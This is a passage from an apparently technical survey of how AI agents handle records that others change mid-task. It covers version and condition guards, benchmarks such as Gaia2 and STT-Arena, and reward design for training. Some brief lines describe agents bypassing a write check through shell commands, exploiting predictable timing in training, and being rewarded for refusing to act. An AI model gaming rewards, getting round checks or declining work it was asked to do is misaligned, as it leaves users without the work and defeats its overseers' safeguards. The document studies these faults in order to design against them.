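| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

These percentages mostly follow from the design of the test. Every dangerous change made an unguarded write unsafe, and 1,600 out of 3,520 is 45.5%. 80% of the harmless changes raised the record's version, and the version guard blocked exactly those. The results show that the guards work as intended on a real database, but not how often an agent would need them.

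In the second row, a program that rereads the record and then writes did no better than one that never checks, because the other writer always acted between the second read and the write. With random timing, the same method almost always worked. In the busiest setting, where sixteen writers each made about 20 changes a second while agents paused for 0.3 seconds, up to 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe. Rereading just before the write kept the rate of unsafe writes at or below 0.2% in every setting.

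With random timing in the busiest setting, the version guard needlessly rejected 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. At that higher share of harmless changes, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version guard and 77.8% with the condition guard.

Edits are much less frequent at a support desk. On the 200 busy tickets a day from the first section, a version guard would reject about 19 writes. If one change in five matters, about 15 of those rejections are needless. At ten seconds for each reread and merge, they would take the agent two and a half minutes a day, and saving that time hardly justifies writing and maintaining a list of conditions. During an incident with one edit a minute, the guard would reject 86% of two-minute attempts, and the list would be worth maintaining.

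### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition guard protects only against problems its designers anticipated. Zheng and colleagues removed conditions one at a time to see what the guard would miss. Without the policy condition, it missed every case in which somebody withdrew permission during the task. Reading the policy from an outdated cache was just as bad. Removing the integrity condition did no harm, because the check for duplicate actions happened to catch the same cases.

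In another test, the condition guard let through all 20 attempts for each of five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover.

| Action | What happens after the agent's read | Global and version guards | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a role | The approval expires | Stop it | Misses it |
| Promote a snapshot | Somebody promotes a newer one | Stop it | Misses it |
| Replace a leaked credential | Another replacement begins | Stop it | Misses it |
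| Delete an unused file | Another job starts using the file | Miss it | Misses it |
| Add workers to a job | The shared quota runs out | Miss it | Misses it |

The cruder guards stopped three hazards that nobody had listed, because those changes raised the record's version. This is a good reason not to treat the condition guard as simply better. In the other two cases, the change was in another table, which even the supposedly global guard didn't cover.

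Adding the missing condition doesn't always fix this. Zheng and colleagues extended the deletion to check that no job was using the file. This worked if the job had registered its use before the deletion began, but if the two overlapped, the database could check data from before the registration. All 100 test deletions with this overlap removed a file in use. The fix was to make both the job and the deletion lock the file's record first, and to check for users only after getting the lock. After that, no unsafe deletion got through, and the median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The job's software also had to change, so the agent's developer couldn't have made the fix alone.

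Shared budgets raise the same problem. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each check the total, see that one credit is left, and transfer one credit. The transfers come from different accounts, so a version check on the accounts finds no conflict, and the team has spent 11. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, requires developers to declare which shared quantities each rule reads and each action changes. It then locks the team's budget while it checks the rule and makes the transfer. In a test with 256 operations and room for 50, MasuGate allowed exactly 50, while a conventional policy engine that received the total with each request allowed about 81.

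Human approval lengthens the gap between the check and the write. MasuGate can either set the money aside while a manager considers a payment or check the rule again after the manager answers. If it checks again, it may refuse a payment that the manager has just approved, because the budget has changed since the manager looked at it.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* describes a prototype, ATR, that handles unlisted changes more cautiously. ATR records the conditions behind a pending action and rechecks those that a change affects. For example, an agent may be about to refund £80 under a limit of £100. If the limit falls to £90, the refund goes ahead. If the customer's display name changes, ATR updates the name and continues. If someone corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective, the agent has to replan. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker issues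 a refund first, ATR blocks the payment. When something the agent relied on changes and no condition covers it, ATR makes the agent replan or blocks the action, so a missing condition usually causes a delay rather than a wrong payment.

This only works if ATR links each action to the facts the agent relied on. In a test that deleted 5% of the links between critical facts and the actions that depended on them, 5.05% of the unsafe actions got through. ATR also can't protect a refund by checking only the order's version when the refund limit is in a separate policy record. In 100 repetitions of that case, every invalid refund went through, but none did once the final write also checked the policy's version.

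### Who should remember the version number

A version guard needs the version number of the record the agent read. The model can include that number in its tool call, or the software that returned the record can store it. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 3,456 proposals. The guard let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases when the models supplied the version, and in none when the software stored it.

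All of those unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, whose own rate was 14.7%. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had read. Suppose it reads version 17 but writes 18 in its call. If nothing has changed, the guard rejects a good promotion. If a failed validation has just raised the version to 18, the numbers match and the bad promotion goes through. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B had a similar rate of 14.8%. The original Qwen and Gemma runs had no unsafe writes, but the larger Qwen3.5-27B had a rate of 1.1% in a later run.

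This mistake is dangerous when version numbers are consecutive whole numbers, because a wrong number can easily be the next one. A long, random ETag would be almost impossible to match by accident, so miscopying it would cause a needless rejection but no harm. Even so, there is little reason to make the model copy a string the software already has. Of the two wrapper designs in the section on version numbers, the one that stores the token and attaches it automatically is safer.

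The software can track only the reads that pass through it. *S-Bus* logs each agent's requests on the server and checks all of them when the agent writes, so the model doesn't have to declare its reads. But agents also use what they read in earlier steps. In the paper's main workload, requests made during a step accounted for only 26.1% of the records that the agent referred to in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session covers more of these records, but it also rejects more writes because of records that the agent has stopped using.

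### What a rejection should tell the model

Zheng and colleagues gave four models different messages after the same rejected writes and counted how often they tried again. Every case involved a dangerous change, so trying again was always wrong.

| What the model receives | All four models | Llama-3.2-3B | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The version changed" and a copy of the record that may be out of date | 48.2% | 96.5% | 31% |
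| "The version changed" and the current record | 26.6% | 86.7% | 5% |
| "A condition failed" and the current record | 5.2% | 13.3% | 2% |
| The failed condition and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The first row partly measures the effect of outdated data. Its copy of the record came from a replica, a duplicate of the database that can lag behind, so a model could reread the record and still see the old value. For three of the models, replacing that copy with the current record prevented most of the unsafe retries. Llama-3.2-3B retried almost regardless of which copy it saw until the message included the fact that a condition had failed. Naming the condition brought a further improvement of 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the team had set in advance as the smallest difference that mattered.

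A model that never retries would get a perfect score in this experiment. But after a harmless audit note, a model should retry with the new version, and a message that makes models give up could leave good work undone. The experiment doesn't measure this problem, which matters with a version guard because many of its rejections follow harmless changes.

The four models were also small (roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters) and ran in compressed form on local computers. Whether a guard stops an outdated write hardly depends on the model, so those results should also apply to larger models. The retry rates probably don't, and a leading model of late 2026 might do well even with the plainest message. Opus 5's behaviour in the clinic task suggests that including the current value would still help.

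### STORM checks every file the agent has read

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for teams of coding agents that combines a version guard with detailed rejections. All the agents work in one shared folder, where each file has a version number. When an agent tries to write to a file, STORM rejects the write if the version number of any file the agent has read has since changed. This is Kung and Robinson's validation step applied to files, and it catches the renamed helper function from the first section, which a check on the edited file alone would miss.

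A rejection includes the current text of the file the agent was trying to edit, the lines that have changed since the agent read it, and a list of other outdated files. STORM then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

Checking everything an agent has read could cause many rejections. An agent that has read ten files as busy as the ticket in the first section would have 63% of its writes rejected after a two-minute gap. STORM reduces rejections by having a manager agent give each worker different files, but it still rejects a write when two workers edit unrelated functions in the same file.

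Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python projects from Commit0, an existing benchmark that provides each project's tests but not its working code. The table shows the share of tests passed, averaged over projects. "Separate copies" is Geng and Neubig's method, in which each agent works alone and the system merges the results.

| Model | One agent | Four agents, separate copies | Four agents, STORM |
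|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but it beat a single agent only with Sonnet. When every test counts equally, which gives the largest projects the most weight, STORM led with all three models. With Sonnet, for example, it scored 46.2% and a single agent scored 20.7%. This makes sense, because a large project gives four agents enough to do.

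The version check explains only part of these scores. STORM also instructs agents to put a comment above each block of code giving its author and purpose. Without the comments, Sonnet's average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, which leaves a lead of about seven points over separate copies and less than five over a single agent. Over the whole set of tests, the score fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, barely above the 24.6% for separate copies. So most of STORM's advantage seems to come from agents knowing what the others intended, which version numbers don't record.

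Agents can also bypass the check by changing files with shell commands, which STORM detects afterwards but can't prevent. A write that passes can still be wrong, because an edit based on current text may not fit with other edits. Nearly all of STORM's failed runs included accepted edits to the same file from different tasks, each based on current text.

### Joining the check and the write in one tool

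Another approach is to shorten the gap between check and use, known in security as "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench for *Mind the Gap*, a set of 66 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. They judged that 56 of the tasks relied on something staying the same between two tool calls.

One of their defences is tool fusing, which replaces a pair of tools with a single tool that runs both steps. This removes the model's reasoning time between the steps, and it cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. For a record edited every 20 minutes, that would reduce the chance of an edit during the gap from 0.14% to 0.006%. Another writer can still make a change between the steps unless the service performs both as one operation, although Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused call as atomic.

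The other two defences had less effect. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable tasks from the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% from the agent's own plans. With all three defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, or from roughly eight tasks to five. The agent's plans came from GPT-4o, an older model. A better monitor would find more pairs to fuse.

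Fusing also means the model can't react to what the check finds. If the fused tool reads a ticket and then pays a refund that the model chose two minutes earlier, the fresh read achieves nothing. The update_event wrapper in the section on version numbers had the same fault. The fused tool also has to include the decision, for example "pay this refund if the ticket still has no fraud flag". That makes it a condition guard with a very short gap between the check and the write, and somebody has to specify the condition.

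### Should tools or the model do the checking?

The first reason to put the check in the tool is that some time passes between a model's last read and the moment the service applies the write, even if the model rereads carefully. Only the service can test a condition and make the change in one step, which takes a fraction of a millisecond.

A guard also works when the model has not seen a change. In ShiftGuard's replays, the condition guard and the version guard with remembered versions recorded no unsafe writes for any model, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The models' confidence scores were no substitute for a guard, because they distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance. The models scored 87% of their proposals in the top tenth of the confidence scale. They had not seen the changes, so their scores could not reflect them.

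However, somebody has to write the conditions for every tool and keep them up to date. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested whether models can draft such descriptions for 100 artificial tools. Given documentation and recordings of successful calls, Claude Opus 4.8 named the required inputs almost perfectly, and 77% of its descriptions matched the reference in every detail. But these requirements were mostly simple ones like "updating an event needs an event identifier". A rule such as "grant the role only while the approval is valid" is harder to recover, because a recording in which every approval was valid doesn't show that validity matters. Babu and Iyer rightly recommend that people review the drafts for risky actions.

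Some relevant facts don't fit into a condition. A colleague may write "please hold off, I'm calling the bank" in a ticket's comments. The ticket still has no fraud flag and the amount is still under the limit, so a guard that tests those fields lets the refund through. A version guard would stop the refund if comments count as part of the record, but only a model or a person can understand the comment. It is therefore sensible to show the model the new text whenever free text changes.

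Many services offer no conditional write. For these, a developer can have the wrapper reread the record just before writing, compare it with the copy the model received, and refuse the write if they differ. This leaves a gap of milliseconds between the check and the write, which is acceptable for a ticket's tags but may not be for a payment. A developer who controls the payment system should put the check in that system instead. A check in the wrapper also doesn't protect the data if the agent can change it another way, such as through a shell. MasuGate's guarantee likewise lapses if an administrator's script changes a budget directly.

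The two kinds of checking can be combined. A guard with a remembered version can catch every write made from an outdated copy. It can let the write through if the only changes are to fields a developer has marked as harmless, and otherwise return it to the model along with what changed. Judging those changes is much easier for the model than watching for them by itself, though it may still misjudge whether one matters, as the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiment occasionally did.

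The agent's next step should depend on why it was writing. If the snapshot failed validation, the agent should tell whoever asked for the promotion. If another worker has already paid the refund, the agent should stop. If the limit has fallen below the refund amount, it might ask a manager. A commit guard can block all three writes, but it can't determine which of these responses is appropriate.

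## Training agents alongside other writers

Agents could practise responding to a blocked write if their training environments had other writers. Developers want an agent's attempts to be repeatable and comparable, so the other writers have to behave the same way in every attempt.

### Outside changes that are repeatable

DynaWeave converts existing static tasks into tasks that change midway. Yang and colleagues (not the group that wrote the position paper on concurrency) write each change before the agent starts and give it one of three triggers.

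| Trigger | When the change happens | Ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed action | Right after the agent finishes a certain tool call | A colleague adds a tag once the agent has read the ticket |
| Virtual clock | At the first step after a set simulated time | A colleague adds a tag at second 4 |
| Seeded chance | With a fixed probability at each step | Each step has a 10% chance of an edit |

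With the first trigger, the agent receives a correct answer that goes out of date before its next decision. The change comes at the same point in every attempt, which suits training methods that compare attempts at the same task. But this trigger doesn't reward an agent for reading the ticket just before writing. That agent encounters the edit as surely as one that reads the ticket at the start, whereas at a real ticket desk, reading later would be safer.

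The virtual clock does reward late reading. After each tool call, the software advances the clock by a fixed duration for that tool. Suppose reading a ticket takes two simulated seconds, searching the refund policy takes five, and a colleague's edit is due at second 4. The agent finishes reading the ticket at second 2 and searching the policy at second 7, and the software then applies the edit. Thinking takes no simulated time, so slow and fast models encounter the edit at the same step. This makes attempts repeatable, but it leaves out much of the delay that exposes agents to outside changes.

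The third trigger uses a random number generator with a fixed seed, a starting number that makes it produce the same sequence every time. If the edit has a 10% chance of happening at each step, there is a 65% chance that it happens during a ten-step attempt. In two attempts with the same seed, the edit happens at the same step, but one agent may be reading the policy at that step while the other has already written to the ticket.

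DynaWeave also controls how much the agent is told about each change. A "loud" change comes with a notification, a "silent" one doesn't, and a "partial" one reveals only some of what happened. Loud changes test how an agent responds to new information, and silent ones also test whether it checks for changes without being told.

The verifier then has to account for the change. Suppose the user moves a requested meeting from 15:30 to 16:00. The original verifier would reject a correct booking, and a verifier with no time check would accept a wrong one, so DynaWeave replaces the expected time and keeps the other checks. If the meeting room becomes unavailable instead, the expected time stays the same, because losing a room doesn't give the agent permission to move the meeting. Each revision to the verifier applies only if the corresponding change happened during the attempt. Where timing matters,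 the verifier checks each of the agent's actions against the requirements in force at that moment.

Yang and colleagues check that each new verifier agrees with the original when the changes are switched off. Their stricter validation also requires the verifier to reject a solution to the old task and accept one adapted to the change.

Measuring how much a mid-task change harms an agent requires running the same task without the change. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 24 tasks, each in two versions. One version gave the agent the final information from the start, and the other gave it older information and announced a correction when the agent first used it. In 52 of the 360 pairs of attempts, the model succeeded only without the correction, and in 20 it succeeded only with it, a net loss of about nine percentage points. Those 20 pairs suggest that single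 attempts vary a lot, so a developer who runs each version once could easily mistake luck for an effect of the correction.

### Gaia2 and its platform

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in a simulated smartphone that changes while they work. The phone has twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs, with 101 tools in total. People wrote 800 scenarios in five categories. The two most relevant here are Adaptability, in which something changes midway, and Time, in which the agent has to act within a certain period. In one Time scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

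Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform that Meta introduced in *ARE* (2025). Each scenario has a graph of events, which can occur at a set time, after another event or after something the agent does. For example, a friend might reply one minute after the agent writes to her. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so long reasoning uses up simulated time. The environment is deterministic for a given starting state and seed, but a slow response from the model's server can still change what the agent is doing when an event occurs.

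Gaia2 has a setting that determines which changes the agent is notified of. The lowest level notifies the agent only when the user contacts it. The default adds emails, messages, order updates, cancelled rides, and calendar entries that other people add or delete. The highest level covers every change, including new products and discount codes. By default, Gaia2 therefore mostly tests whether agents respond to changes they are notified of. A developer could use the lowest level to train agents to check for changes themselves.

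Notifications don't always reach the agent immediately. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) moved Gaia2 to a system that runs other companies' agent software without modification. In one scenario, three people delete a calendar event and a cab arrives, all within about a second. Claude Code received the first notification and started reasoning about it. The other three waited in a queue for about seven seconds, until its next tool call returned. Across all of Claude Code's runs, 36% of notifications arrived while it was in the middle of such work.

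Jung and colleagues' clock runs at normal speed while the agent is busy and skips ahead when the agent is idle. In a scenario where four friends replied to an invitation over 200 seconds, the clock jumped 102 seconds to the first reply. A developer can therefore include changes that come hours or days apart without waiting for them.

Gaia2's verifier compares the agent's writes with a list of required ones and doesn't limit reads. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 98% of 450 attempts. When *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) moved the scenarios to a common testing framework, the reference solutions for all 800 passed, so low scores are unlikely to come from impossible tasks.

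*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) adapts the scenarios to compare agents across languages, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses 128 of them as a test. As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* listed only submissions from 2025, so newer scores have to come from papers like these.

| Model | Tested by | Average of five categories | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | Froger and colleagues | 48.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
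| GLM-5.1 | Yang and colleagues | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yang and colleagues | 56.4% | 55.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | Jung and colleagues | 62.8% | At most 37.5% | At most 34.4% |

Froger and colleagues report 42.1% for GPT-5, a figure that includes two further categories. The upper limits in the last row are the best results from any of the 15 combinations of model and agent software that Jung and colleagues tried. Their agents and grading differ from the others', so the last row isn't directly comparable with the rest.

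The grading rules matter most for Time tasks. Under the original rules, the verifier judges the agent when the agent first messages the user, and ends the run if the agent fails. If that message is a progress report, the verifier judges only what the agent has done so far. When Jung and colleagues tried those rules, every Time attempt failed, even when the agent later finished on time, so they grade the whole run instead. Slow reasoning also lowers scores. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during reasoning, GPT-5's Time score rose from zero to 34.4%.

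According to slides from a conference talk on the *GAIA2* benchmark, strong models read far more before their first write than weak ones do. This could just be thorough searching, and it doesn't show that strong models reread anything.

### Training on tasks that change

Yang and colleagues used DynaWeave to produce 2,095 scenarios in 36 environments, with 3,414 changes in total. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solve each scenario, then trained three smaller Qwen3.5 models to imitate its recorded attempts. They tested the smaller models on the benchmarks Gaia2, CostBench and ToolMaze. In CostBench, agents plan trips while prices, preferences and available tools change. In ToolMaze, tools fail or return corrupted answers.

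The results for the model with 4 billion parameters were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia2, average | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Gaia2, Adaptability | 0% | 0% |
| Gaia2, Search | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| CostBench, tasks completed | 72.41% | 90.81% |
| CostBench, invalid tool calls | 13.98% | 2.47% |
| ToolMaze, overall score | 26.26 | 29.99 |
| ToolMaze, success when tools work | 57.25% | 65.00% |
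| ToolMaze, success when tools fail | 21.25% | 25.38% |

The Gaia2 percentages are consistent with 96 attempts in each category, so the higher average probably means 24 successes in 480 attempts instead of 16. None of the additional successes was in Adaptability, the category closest to the training. The 9-billion-parameter model did improve in that category, but only from 0% to 2.1%, or about two successes.

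Much of this improvement could come from practice with tools in general. The model made far fewer invalid calls on CostBench, and its success rate on ToolMaze rose by more percentage points when the tools worked than when they failed (though by less in proportion). Without a model trained on equally many recordings of unchanging tasks for comparison, the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from training on tasks that change.

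The best evidence that the changes matter comes from an experiment that left out one kind of change at a time. Each training set had 1,048 recordings. Changes to the environment's state, such as another customer booking a room, most resemble the effects of a second writer.

| Training set for the 4B model | CostBench, completed | ToolMaze, overall | ToolMaze, tools work | ToolMaze, tools fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
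| No training | 72.41% | 26.26 | 57.25% | 21.25% |
| All kinds of change | 87.08% | 28.91 | 61.75% | 24.13% |
| Without changes to the environment's state | 82.68% | 24.85 | 61.00% | 19.06% |
| Without changes to the user's request | 50.39% | 26.86 | 61.25% | 22.31% |
| Without outside news, such as a storm warning | 80.58% | 26.45 | 64.50% | 21.19% |

Training without changes to the environment's state raised success with working tools but lowered success with failing tools below the untrained model's. General practice with tools can't explain that drop. It resembles Lv and colleagues' finding that models trained only on clean examples handled tool errors worse than before. However, the drop is only about two percentage points, and the training sets may have covered different tasks. The 22-point drop on CostBench when training left out changes to the user's request is harder to attribute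 to chance.

These tests hardly cover lost updates, since CostBench and ToolMaze contain no colleague whose edit the agent could erase. DynaWeave filters out changes that have no meaningful effect on the task, so an agent that learns only from its training scenarios gets little practice at recognising that a change doesn't matter.

### STT-Arena and its trained model

*STT-Arena* has 227 tasks in which a deadline, a location or both change midway. For example, a clinic may change its closing time to noon after a van has left to deliver insulin there. In 30 tasks, the change makes success impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user. The best model in the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 35.39%.

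A comparison of successful and failed attempts found three common errors:

- The agent keeps following its old plan after the environment has changed, often by repeating nearly the same call.
- It notices that something is wrong but misjudges the cause, as with the regulatory restriction in the first section.
- It adjusts its plan but doesn't check whether the result meets the new requirements.

The last error is easy to miss because every call may succeed. One agent reassigned some resources and stopped while part of the demand was still unmet.

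The benchmark's developers also made a static version of the tasks, without the changes, and tested four models on it. All four did better, and their ranking was substantially different. The developers suggest that models may be fitted too closely to static tests. With only four models, some of the reordering could be chance, but all four scored lower with the changes, which shows that the changes add difficulty.

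The same pipeline produced training data for a model called STT-Agent. Its developers edited recordings of successful attempts to remove blind retries and add a fresh read after each change and a final check. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 2,212 of these recordings and then used reinforcement learning.

| Model | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.57% |
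| STT-Agent, imitation only | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.11% |
| STT-Agent, with reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.8% | 52.2% | 35.39% |

STT-Agent beats several large frontier models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro at 26.29%, but it scores below all five closed models in the study and three open ones. The abstract's statement that it outperforms frontier models is therefore true of only some of them. The improvement is still large for such a small model.

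About 43% of that improvement comes from the impossible tasks, which make up 13% of the benchmark. An agent that declared every task impossible would score about 13.2%, more than the untrained Qwen3-4B. STT-Agent's success on solvable tasks also doubled, so it learned more than to declare tasks impossible.

Editing the recordings also reduced the trained agent's tool calls, so an agent can be taught to look again after a change without being taught to look constantly. The model trained on unedited recordings averaged 32.7 calls per task and scored 23.10%, while the one trained on edited recordings averaged 15.3 calls and scored 25.11%. The untrained model averaged 7.6 calls.

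This study also has no comparison model trained on the same number of unchanging tasks. Because the training and test tasks come from the same pipeline, STT-Agent may have learned the benchmark's style as well as how to adapt.

### A ticket endpoint with a second writer

None of these training sets is built around version tokens and rejected writes. A small environment for that could have four tools:

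```
get_ticket(id)                   returns tags, amount and version
get_refund_limit()               returns the current limit
update_tags(id, tags, version)   returns the new version, or a
                                 conflict with the current ticket
report(text)                     ends the task
```

The agent has to add the tag "approved" if the refund is within the limit and the ticket has no fraud flag. Otherwise it must leave the tags alone and report why. A script plays the other writer, in four kinds of task:

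- **No change:** nobody else writes anything.
- **Harmless change:** a colleague adds the tag "called-back".
- **Fraud flag:** a colleague adds "fraud-review".
- **Lower limit:** someone reduces the refund limit to less than the ticket's amount. The ticket's version stays the same, so the endpoint would accept an outdated approval.

The agent receives a reward of 1 if its decision was right when it acted and the colleague's tag is still there at the end. When approval is the right decision, both writers' changes must therefore survive. Each extra read subtracts 0.01 from the reward. The environment records who made each change, so the verifier can check whether the agent removed a colleague's tag.

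The table gives the reward for several habits. These figures are arithmetic, not experimental results.

| What the agent does | No change | Harmless change | Fraud flag | Lower limit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the limit once before writing, and thinks again after a conflict | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Keeps rereading until something changes, up to 20 times | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
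| Thinks again after a conflict but never rereads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Merges the tags automatically after a conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives up at every conflict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reports a problem without trying to write | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Resends its old tags with the new version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the developer had included only the fraud flag and the lower limit, because those are the changes that cause damage, the agent that never tries to write would earn 1.00 and the careful one 0.99. Training would then favour giving up. Tasks with harmless changes or no changes prevent this, because the agent has to finish the job in them. The developer can also require the report to name what changed, so that an agent doesn't get credit for refusing by luck.

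Constant rereading needs a different remedy, which is to include tasks where nothing changes. If something changed in every task, an agent that kept rereading the records until it saw a change would get as much reward as a careful one. It gets less only when nothing changes and it is penalized for reading the records 20 times for no reason. Gaia2 offers an alternative to penalizing reads. Its clock runs while the agent works, so unnecessary reading can make the agent miss a deadline.

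The penalty for a read also determines how much risk the agent learns to accept. At 0.01, rereading the limit is worthwhile if the chance of a change that matters is above 1%. In this environment that chance is 25%, so the agent would learn to reread every time, even when a record hardly ever changes. A better version would vary the risk and give the agent clues to it, such as the number of recent edits. The agent could then learn to apply the rule for rereading from the section on training without other writers.

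Agents can also exploit predictable timing. If the colleague always edits right after the first read, the agent can learn to read twice in quick succession and then reason for two minutes, wrongly assuming that no more edits will come. The timing should therefore vary between tasks but stay the same for all attempts at one task. Some edits should come immediately before the write, when only the version token can detect them.

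In their position paper, Yang and colleagues recommend rewards that penalise unnecessary conflicts and wasted retries. In this environment, it makes more sense to penalise an agent for resending the same outdated request, which can never succeed. Penalising every rejected write would be a mistake, because an agent that works from a recent copy, gets a rejection and merges correctly has done nothing wrong, and a penalty might teach it to hesitate.

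EnvOS, whose clinic and insurance tasks appear in the section on current agents, could be adapted for training in a similar way. It would also need more tasks in which the change is harmless.

### What scripted colleagues leave out

A scripted colleague edits the ticket but doesn't react to what the agent does next. If an agent deletes a real colleague's fraud flag, the colleague may put it back, leave an angry comment, or phone the customer. An agent that has practised only with scripts has never had to deal with such reactions. The developer could script a few of them, but would have to think of them in advance.

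People also explain themselves in many ways. If the script always uses the tag "fraud-review", the agent may learn to stop at that tag but not at a comment like "please wait, I'm checking with the bank". A language model could write hundreds of such comments before training starts. Because the comments would be fixed, every attempt would still be repeatable.

Realistic timing is hard to invent because real edits come in bursts. A company could replay the edits from its old tickets, with the names removed. The agent would then see realistic timing and wording, but the recorded colleagues wouldn't react to anything it did.

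Other learning agents raise a further problem because their behaviour changes. If two copies of an agent have both learned to leave a ticket alone when someone else is working on it, each could see the other's activity and withdraw, leaving the customer without an answer. A script that always finishes its edit would never expose this fault. Gaia2's experiments with several agents don't expose it either, because the additional agents run individual apps and act only when the main agent asks them to.

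Training the agents together would let such faults appear, but each agent's environment would then keep changing as the others learned. The position paper suggests giving the agents shared rewards and training them with information about one another that they won't have once deployed. This is possible when one developer controls all the agents. But a company may buy its refund agent from one supplier and its fraud agent from another, and an update to either can change the conditions the other works under.
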